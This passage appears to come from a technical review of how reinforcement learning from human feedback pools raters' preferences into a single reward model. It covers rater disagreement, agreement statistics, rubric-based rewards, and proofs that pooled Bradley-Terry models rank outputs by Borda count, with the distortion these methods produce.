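Developers who collect several opinions on each pair may still lose the disagreement between raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends three raters for each pair, and says to discard pairs on which fewer than 70% agree. Two out of three is 67%, so this rule keeps only the unanimous pairs. It removes careless choices, but it also makes a divided population look almost unanimous. If 70% of the population wants a one-sentence answer and 30% wants a plan, the rule discards 63% of such pairs, and 93% of those that remain favour the one-sentence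 answer.

### Many parts, one score

A reward is single if the same answer to the same prompt gets the same score no matter who sent the prompt. Several methods use many models, criteria or principles and still produce a single reward.

Christiano and colleagues, for example, averaged three networks trained on comparisons from the same pool. With unlimited data, the networks would give much the same scores, even if half the raters wanted the opposite of what the other half wanted.

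Another method scores several qualities separately and then combines them using fixed weights. Suppose the one-sentence answer gets 0.9 for brevity and 0.4 for detail, while the plan gets 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, the one-sentence answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If detail has a weight of 0.7 and brevity 0.3, the plan wins by 0.72 to 0.55. People who disagree about the two answers may weight these qualities differently, but developers who use the same weights for everyone apply one ranking to all of them. The same issue applies to the reward signals that OpenAI combined for the GPT-4o update.

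AI systems can also replace human raters. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles for a language model to apply. Conitzer and colleagues describe how the method produces two kinds of training data. To produce examples for supervised fine-tuning, a program repeatedly picks a principle and prompts the model to revise its latest answer to follow it. To produce comparisons, the program gives a feedback model a prompt, some of the principles and two answers labelled A and B. It records the probability that the feedback model assigns to each label, and developers then train a reward model on these probabilities.

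A recorded probability of 70% for answer A reflects one model's uncertainty, not a division between people. Premise 3 is then almost automatically true, because there is only one rater. But people can still disagree about which principles to include on the list. Conitzer and colleagues note that somebody has to decide who contributes to it, and that the original researchers admitted to choosing their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

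Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt, are a newer version of the same idea. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a language model assesses an answer against each criterion, and a program combines the results into one number. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks with no answer that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) includes creative writing among these tasks, but the argument from shared standards is weakest there because, as the survey acknowledges, the quality of creative writing can be inherently subjective.

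Someone still has to choose the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a language model a question and a reference answer and asks it to write a rubric. Each item has a weight and is categorized as essential, important, optional or pitfall. The instructions call for an optional item about conciseness "if brevity is valued". For the question about sleep, whether brevity is valued depends on who is asking, which neither the question nor the reference answer indicates.

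Developers can also learn rubrics from comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge answers by them. The rubric varies by prompt but is the same for every person. Each pair of answers in the data has one label marking the better answer, and training rewards both models when the judge reproduces that label. A criterion that matters only to a minority is therefore useful only if it helps predict the label.

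The usual tests of reward models rest on the same assumption. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists where the correct answers in several of these tests come from. HelpSteer3 uses a majority vote, LitBench counts upvotes, and a test of writing quality uses one person's choice. A reward model that correctly predicted a dissenting reader's preference would score lower on a test based on majority votes.

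### What current training uses

For open-ended tasks, developers now have alternatives to reward models fitted to human comparisons. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), developers' recent technical reports identify rubrics, judgments by language models and programmatic checks as practical sources of reward in large-scale training.

For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaces the conventional reward model with rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about an answer before judging it. The model being trained judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judgments. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

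DeepSeek still scores every answer, because it trains with group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. DeepSeek describes nothing that would make this score depend on the user. Because people supply so few of the judgments, premises 1 to 3 matter less than they did for InstructGPT, but premise 5 matters just as much.

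DeepSeek also trains more than ten specialist models and merges them into one. The final policy π minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists:

w₁ · KL(π, E₁) + w₂ · KL(π, E₂) + …

E₁, E₂ and so on are the specialists, and their weights usually reflect their importance. The specialists cover subjects such as mathematics and programming, not groups of people with different preferences.

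Anthropic and OpenAI disclose less about their rewards, but each publishes a single account of how its models should behave. Anthropic (2026) says it trained Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to act on the values in Claude's constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) applies to all the company's mainline, general-access models, although some specialised models do not fully fit it. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses these principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers, so Anthropic does not rely solely on human feedback. These sources show that Anthropic has one set of values for its ordinary users, but they do not explain how it calculates rewards.

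For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. The company says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The survey gave a wider range of people a say in the Model Spec, but the changes still went into one document for all users.

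In March 2026, OpenAI described custom instructions and memory as features of the product around the model. It also said that the Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not how it trains its models, so the Model Spec cannot establish whether OpenAI uses a single reward model. These companies say users can adapt a model through what they tell it and through product settings, but none of their accounts describes a reward that varies from person to person.

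## What disagreement between raters consists of

When two raters pick different answers about sleep, the data looks the same whether one of them misclicked or they want different things. Several other kinds of disagreement also look identical.

### Five kinds of disagreement

A slip is a choice the rater would take back after a second look. The rater may have pressed the wrong button, or missed that a summary had swapped two people's names.

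Sometimes a rater has no settled preference. A rater who sees two equally polite greetings still has to click one, and might click the other a week later. The choice may depend on the order of the greetings or on a word that happened to stand out.

When a task is unclear, raters may in effect answer different questions. Suppose a prompt asks for a short summary of a meeting, and one rater takes "short" to mean a line while another takes it to mean a page. Both may choose carefully, and they might agree completely if they knew what the user meant.

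Raters differ in taste when they understand the task the same way but consistently prefer different things. For example, one rater may want a sentence about sleep while another wants a plan, and neither thinks the other is wrong.

Raters differ in values when they have a lasting disagreement about what a system should do, whoever is asking. For example, if a user requests a one-sided essay against abortion, one rater may think the chatbot should write it, while another may think it should include the other side. A preference for short answers, by contrast, applies only to the answers the rater receives.

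Developers can look for each kind of disagreement by asking the question again, rewording it, clarifying the instructions or checking the rater's other choices. The table shows what results to expect.

| | Ask again days later | Reword or reorder | Clarify the instructions | Check other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Rater usually corrects it | Rater usually corrects it | Little change | This choice is out of line |
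| Unstable or absent opinion | Answer often changes | Answer often changes | Little change | No clear pattern |
| Unclear task | Same answer | Same answer | Raters converge | Choices fit one reading of the task |
| Difference of taste | Same answer | Same answer | Raters still disagree | Choices follow a feature such as length |
| Difference of values | Same answer | Same answer | Raters still disagree | Choices follow a principle |

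A rater who judges the same comparison twice may change their answer because of a slip or an unstable opinion. To tell these apart, developers can show raters both answers and ask whether one was a mistake, or measure how often raters choose wrongly when the right choice is obvious. Taste and values are also easy to confuse. A rater who prefers a refusal may simply like short answers, but a liking for short answers doesn't explain the choice if the same rater prefers long refusals to short, compliant answers.

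### How often raters agree

Raters agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people picked the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time, compared with 50% if there were two options. The last column of the table below corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

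The table also includes *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for which 16 experts compared pairs of research reports. Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | Researchers with each other | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
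| | Hired raters with each other | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Researchers with hired raters | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| | Hired raters with each other | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Researchers with hired raters | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | New raters with each other | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
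| Research reports | Experts with each other | 2 | 71.4% | 0.43 |

The figures for hired raters in the GPT-2 experiments are uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix conflict. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and hired raters, while the appendix gives those numbers as the agreement among hired raters. The table follows the appendix, which is more detailed. On either reading, both rates are much lower than the researchers' agreement with one another.

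Even so, the researchers picked different texts about 40% of the time. They had written the instructions and were trying to be consistent, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Many of the texts came from the same policy and were very similar. Ziegler and colleagues add that when comparing summaries, each option often had a different fault, so a rater had to decide, for example, whether leaving out an important point was worse than repeating one.

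Averaging over more raters treats such disagreement as noise, and the researchers warn that this "does not resolve all the practical difficulties with ambiguity". With enough raters, the average shows precisely how often people choose the repetitive summary over the incomplete one, but not whether they disagree about which fault is worse or about what the summary is for. The researchers suggest asking raters instead to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

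Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, which would have kept some disagreement out of the data. New raters who had not taken the screening test agreed with one another slightly more often than the raters who produced the training data. The high agreement therefore doesn't seem to depend on screening, although the two groups may have judged different outputs.

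The experts on research reports agreed more about law (0.50 after correcting for chance) and science (0.48) than about daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Agreement may be lower in the arts because taste matters more there, or because instructions are harder to make precise. Even for law, agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

The paper's three experts all agreed on 57.8% of pairs, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match about 86% of the individual choices. That is higher than the experts' 71.4% agreement, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their choices. The paper's model reached 66%, so more of its errors may be avoidable than the paper suggests.

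These rates don't measure how often raters would agree with themselves. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people compared the same chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which was also an option.

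If every pair were alike and there were no ties, a rater who picked their usual favourite 80% of the time would give the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two raters with the same favourite and the same inconsistency would also agree 68% of the time, which is close to the rate for InstructGPT's training raters. Inconsistency alone could therefore produce a lot of disagreement between raters, but how much it does produce is unclear because the two projects used different tasks.

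### What contested answers differ in

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined contested comparisons by hand to find out why raters had disagreed. Earlier public datasets either had one rater per pair or merged several raters' choices into a single label. The researchers released the individual choices behind two of these datasets, with help from the datasets' creators.

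MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each of its answers from 1 to 5, so the researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the scores. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

The researchers counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was strong. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were contested. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

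These percentages alone do not show that people want different things. With four raters, one mistake is enough to break unanimity. If each rater independently picked the better answer 84% of the time, all four would agree on only about half the pairs.

The researchers developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded another 50 pairs from each to check that they applied the list the same way. They found ten causes in four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

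| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Underspecified prompt | Pretending to be a database server: describe the server, or act like one | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 356 or 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
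| Style | Complexity | A simpler or more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
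| Errors | False or broken answers | Two answers naming different, unsuitable algorithms | 14% | 24% |

Differences in style are roughly a matter of taste, and many disagreements about refusals are about values. The refusals were mostly in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of them.

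The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so length can look like the cause of a disagreement even if a rater had no firm opinion. The "errors" class covers mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant. No class covers raters who misclicked or would have chosen differently the next day. The table is good evidence of how contested answers differ, but it can't show how many of the preferences were stable.

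The researchers also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One version learned from the majority's choice for each pair and the other from every rater's choice. The table shows the average probability each version gave to its own predicted winner for new pairs in MultiPref.

| What the human raters did | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every choice |
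|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Contested the pair | 80% | 66% |
| Contested it with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66% | 58% |

Replacing a split vote with the majority's choice removes the disagreement from the data, so the first version was, as expected, confident about contested pairs. Training on every choice made the model less confident about all kinds of pairs, but its confidence was still similar for contested pairs and pairs people agreed on. On HelpSteer2, both versions were only slightly less confident about contested pairs.

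A small gap between a Bradley-Terry model's two scores did not reliably identify contested pairs. When the gap was used to rank pairs by disagreement, these models ranked a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a pair with high agreement 44% to 49% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from chance. Reward models that predicted a range of scores for each answer did better, with the best version reaching 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2.

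Language models acting as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner for 74% of the pairs that raters disagreed on and 73% of pairs with high agreement. When raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favoured complying 68% of the time and refusing 18% of the time. If a language model replaces human raters, such cases therefore still have to be decided, and the outcome depends on the model's own tendencies.

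### Who the raters are

Zhang and colleagues knew that raters disagreed but had little information about the raters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and linked each person's judgments to a detailed profile. Participants described their background, their values and the qualities they wanted in a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models at the end of 2023. The sample included groups of about 300 people chosen to resemble the UK and US populations, but everyone spoke English and the full sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

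Participants wrote their own prompts. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about a topic on which people in their community would disagree. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The program recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at each later turn.

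The researchers gave no instructions about what makes a good answer, so participants could apply their own standards. They mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, giving these average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values. That score averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26, so many people thought it important and many did not.

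Model rankings also varied between groups. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. These differences are hard to interpret because people in different places may have discussed different things, and rankings based on only 100 participants were very noisy.

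Kirk and colleagues also looked at groups of people who had asked almost the same question. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within these groups, so the choice of topic cannot explain all the variation.

No model was the favourite of a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model won 45% of the time when it appeared with other models, compared with the 25% expected if people picked one of four answers at random. Kirk and colleagues infer that we shouldn't expect any single model to satisfy everyone. That is plausible, but people with identical tastes could produce the same figure if different models gave the best answers to different prompts.

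What people said they wanted was also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have obscured the connection. The weak relationship still means that a survey of someone's values may be a poor substitute for watching what that person chooses, and that a single choice may be weak evidence of the person's values.

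*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) made individuals easier to compare by having 100 people in the US score how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were borderline cases, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in connection with self-harm.

They then tested whether a person's scores for some prompts helped predict the same person's scores for others. They gave GPT-5 a participant's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict the scores for the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with about 26 when it was given the group's average scores instead. If people had been scoring at random, their own scores for other prompts would not have helped. But some of the improvement may have come from learning how a person used the scale, since someone who gives high scores to everything is predictable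 without necessarily having unusual values.

Demographic and psychological traits explained much less of the variation in scores, only about 2% together, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Even so, a reward model given a rater's age and politics would miss most of what makes that person's judgments distinctive.

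### Raters who disagree with themselves

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should find out whether raters have preferences before deciding how to combine them. It cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. It also cites experiments in which people judged a medical treatment differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. On this view, people often form a judgment when someone asks for it, using whatever stands out at that moment.

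Some participants in the PRISM dataset gave different scores to the same reply. One received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in response to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether people can bury geocaches, the hidden containers in a treasure-hunting game.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical answers from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention. In one of these, a chatbot merely repeated the user's words and received scores of 91 and 50. Only one case looked to them like a real but unsettled view.

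PluriHarms compared pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17% of these comparisons, the same person's scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

Some people clearly give inconsistent scores, but the evidence is too weak to say how common this is. The 44 cases all come from pairs with a large difference in scores, so they can't show how often people score consistently. The classification was also partly circular, because the coders used the type of content to decide whether a real preference was plausible. All 18 inconsistencies about greetings and other generic exchanges counted as non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

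PRISM's design could also explain some of the 44 cases. Participants scored opening answers side by side, and the search for repeats allowed the competing answers to differ. A participant might score the same plain greeting higher next to three clumsy ones than next to a livelier one. Before switching to comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues tried scores from 1 to 10 and noticed that raters adjusted their scores as the quality of the outputs changed.

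In later turns, participants scored two answers from the same model. If the two were identical, they would pass all the listed filters and count as a repeat, even though the person saw them at the same time. This may have happened with a message thanking the chatbot for its "very helpful advice". The reply was about investing and got scores of 100 and 50. It seems unlikely that someone typed that message twice and received the same reply.

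The wider estimates are even less reliable. The researchers report that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM, or 20%, had inconsistent scores, but only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer. In the other 71, people may have been right to give different scores. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, however, the researchers found 43,933 similar pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Participants had only about five conversations each, so this larger pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which participants were supposed to tell apart.

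The headline figure for PluriHarms, 36%, has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts that a program had matched as similar. One researcher then decided that only three of the pairs were equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, so people should have scored the two differently. For the equivalent pairs, 71% of the scores were within 15 points of each other. The rate of large differences varied from 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs to 24% for the reactor prompts. The second reactor prompt refers to maximising power output and got a lower average score, so some people may have seen a real difference.

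A separate survey tested rewording with just 15 people. Two of them (about 13%) scored equivalent prompts at least 15 points apart.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They measured consistency differently for this result. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores.

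For this measure, raters never score the same prompt twice. The prompts in a theme are different requests, and Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful they were. Suppose one rater scores all four self-harm prompts 95, while another scores them 20, 40, 70 and 95 because each is more dangerous than the last. If their other scores vary equally, the first rater counts as more consistent, even though the second may be judging more carefully.

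The 18.6% figure is also hard to match with the paper's appendix. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took their majority verdict. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% may come from adding these together, which gives 28 changes, or 18.7%. The paper does not report how many verdicts would change with a random half of the raters, but some probably would, because so many prompts are borderline.

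Still, in the simulation, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only those raters would make the training data stricter. Developers trying to remove noise might also remove people with more permissive views without realizing it. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

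### What instability means for pooling and personalisation

Pooled results can be stable even when individual choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) studied where people prefer advertisements to appear in chatbot answers. It repeatedly split the human judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Individual inconsistencies largely cancel out with enough data, as long as they don't all lean in the same direction.

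But a pooled result can be reproducible without reflecting what people want. If most raters respond to an alarming word or to whichever answer comes first, two halves of the data will contain the same bias. Developers can reduce the effect of order by randomising it, as *LLMAdBench* did. A bias caused by wording stays in the data, and the reward model learns it as a preference.

Unstable opinions are a bigger problem for personalisation than for a single reward model, because each person makes fewer choices over which inconsistencies can cancel out. If a rater picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, one choice will point to the wrong favourite one time in five, and the majority of three choices will do so about one time in ten. If the rater has no favourite at all, a personalised reward model can only learn from chance variation in their choices. Personalisation therefore still depends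 on whether people's choices reflect real preferences.

The evidence still gives some reason to model individual preferences. In PluriHarms, a person's scores for some prompts helped predict their scores for others, and people in the three-day test usually stuck to their strong preferences. A personalised reward model would do best to rely on patterns that recur across many choices, such as picking the shorter answer, and to use the pooled score when a person shows no pattern.

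Checking whether raters give stable answers need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is enough to detect only very inconsistent raters. If someone gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, their true rate of consistency could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

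Repeated ratings also can't show that a task is unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Each rater could give the same answers every time, so a developer who saw only the repeated ratings might build a separate reward model for each person when a clearer question would have been enough.

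## What a pooled reward model computes when raters differ

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they prefer answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or answers with other content. Most users come from high-income families and prefer the other content.

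Suppose 80% of raters gain 0.1 from the other content and 0 from the grant information, while 20% gain 10 from the grant information and 0 from the other content. The average utility is 2 for the grant information (0.2 × 10) and 0.08 for the other content (0.8 × 0.1). But if all raters pick what they prefer, the other content wins 80% of the comparisons, so its fitted score is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the policy starts from an even split and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy produces the other content about a million times as often as the grant information.

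The raters' incomes are hidden context because they affect the raters' choices but are not inputs to the reward model. The fitted scores follow the majority when there are two options and a voting rule when there are more.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks the outputs for a prompt in order of their Borda counts. An output's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another output, averaged over the other outputs. In an election by Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks a rival lower.

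The theorem assumes that developers sample all pairs equally often, have unlimited comparisons, and use a reward model that can give any output any score. In practice, raters see only a few outputs for each prompt, and a neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores.

The proof is short. Write p(A, C) for the share of choices that favour A over C, and σ for the logistic function.

1. The loss is lowest when its slope with respect to every score is zero. For output A, this means that the sum of σ(r(A) − r(C)) over all the other outputs C equals the sum of p(A, C). In other words, the model predicts the right total number of wins for each output.
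2. Add ½ to both sides, as if A had also tied with itself. The left side becomes S(r(A)), where S(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(C)) over all the outputs, including A. The function S is the same for every output.
3. S(t) rises with t. An output with more wins must therefore have a higher score, and an output with a higher score must have more wins.

A Borda count records how many options an output beats, but not by how much. In the grant example, a gain of 10 and a gain of 0.1 each count as one win. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that using a Borda count amounts to replacing each person's utility for an output with its percentile among that person's utilities for all the options, then averaging the percentiles across people.

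Pooling can fail even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options.

| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Sixty percent of raters prefer A to both B and C. But B beats C in 90% of comparisons, which gives B a higher Borda count than A. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A 54% of the time, although A wins 60% of those comparisons.

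Different instructions to raters can also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset of chatbot answers, with half the comparisons labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for the pooled model, which was trained on both.

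The researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the comparisons for the opposite goal. This made the conflict sharper than in the original data, where the prompt usually revealed which instructions applied. The 25% therefore shows that pooling can cause this failure, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

### When the ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores rank outputs by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent across outputs and all come from the same distribution. The distribution can be normal or uniform, for example, so the deviations don't have to be the Gumbel errors of the Bradley-Terry model.

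When every output has the same spread of opinion around its average, the output with the higher average wins more often against any rival. Variation from raters' momentary lapses of attention could plausibly meet this condition.

When raters differ in taste, their deviations from the average are usually not independent. Someone who likes one short answer more than most people do will probably like other short answers too. The deviations can also differ in size. In the grant example, they are +8 and −2 for the information, and +0.02 and −0.08 for the other content.

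The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and pooling often gives the right order without it. If one answer is correct and another is nonsense, nearly all raters will prefer the correct one, however much their tastes differ otherwise.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A better algorithm would not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations that make identical choices. In both, everyone values output A at 0. In one, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the other, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. B wins half the comparisons either way, so an algorithm must give the same answer for both populations and will be wrong about one.

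These people never make errors, but errors can show how much people care. Suppose the raters in the grant example follow the Bradley-Terry model with the utilities given above. The high-income raters hardly care, so they pick the other content only 52% of the time, while the low-income raters almost always pick the information. The information wins 58% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first.

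But this doesn't always work. If the high-income raters preferred the other content by 0.51 instead of 0.1, the pooled choices would split evenly, although average utility would still be about 1.6 higher for the information. Swapping the two options gives another even split, but with average utility about 1.6 higher for the other content. Shirali and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any continuous model of how people choose, as long as there are at least two kinds of rater.

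### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose, using the concept of distortion from voting theory. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that some population could get only a third of the average utility available to it.

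In their model, every utility is between 0 and 1, and a person with utilities u picks A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))). Here β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities. People choose at random when β = 0 and almost always pick the output with higher utility when β is large. The researchers suggest a value of about 4.6, at which someone choosing between the best and worst possible outputs picks the worst 1% of the time.

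At this value, no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.34 if each person makes only one comparison. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, so small differences in utility have a disproportionate effect on choices. A utility gap of 0.01 moves the choice probability by about 1.15 percentage points, while a gap of 1 moves it by only 49 points, from 50% to 99%. Mild preferences therefore count about 2.34 times as much per unit of utility as the strongest ones.

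Suppose 2.3% of people value one special output at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special output at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every output then wins half its comparisons against every other. The special output has a higher average utility, 0.023 versus 0.0098 for each of the others, but anonymous comparisons don't reveal which output is special. If there are many outputs, any method that uses only these comparisons will probably pick an ordinary one.

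Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, achieves this best possible guarantee. Without a KL limit, it is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule that picks a winner at random using probabilities that no other set of probabilities would beat.

The proof relies on a Nash policy winning at least half its comparisons against every other permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Since mild preferences count at most 2.34 times as much per unit as strong ones, a policy that wins half the time must have at least 1/2.34 of its opponent's average utility.

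RLHF lacks this guarantee because it picks the output with the highest Borda count. That output does well on average against all the others, including poor ones, but it may lose to the best one. Gölz and colleagues' results imply that, at β = 4.6 with no KL limit, RLHF's distortion is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. The table shows how the distortion grows when β is large.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
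|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most on the order of β² | At least exponential in β |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. All these results are for a single prompt with unlimited comparisons, so they leave out errors from limited data or from generalising between prompts.

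### Why a KL limit makes RLHF worse

Gölz and colleagues use a hard limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty, but prove that the two lead to the same policies. The limit can force the policy to choose between outputs whose scores are misleading, so it can hurt RLHF's performance even when compared only with the best policy under the same limit.

Here is a version of their example at β = 4.6.

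| Output | Utility for 96% of people | Utility for 4% of people | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B depend mainly on how often each beats C. B then scores slightly higher, even though people comparing A and B directly would choose A 70% of the time.

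Without a KL limit this wouldn't matter, because C has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the reference model almost never produces C, a policy that has to stay close to it can't produce C often either, which leaves A and B. RLHF chooses B, which has an average utility of about 0.04, compared with 0.21 for A. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between A and B and chooses A.

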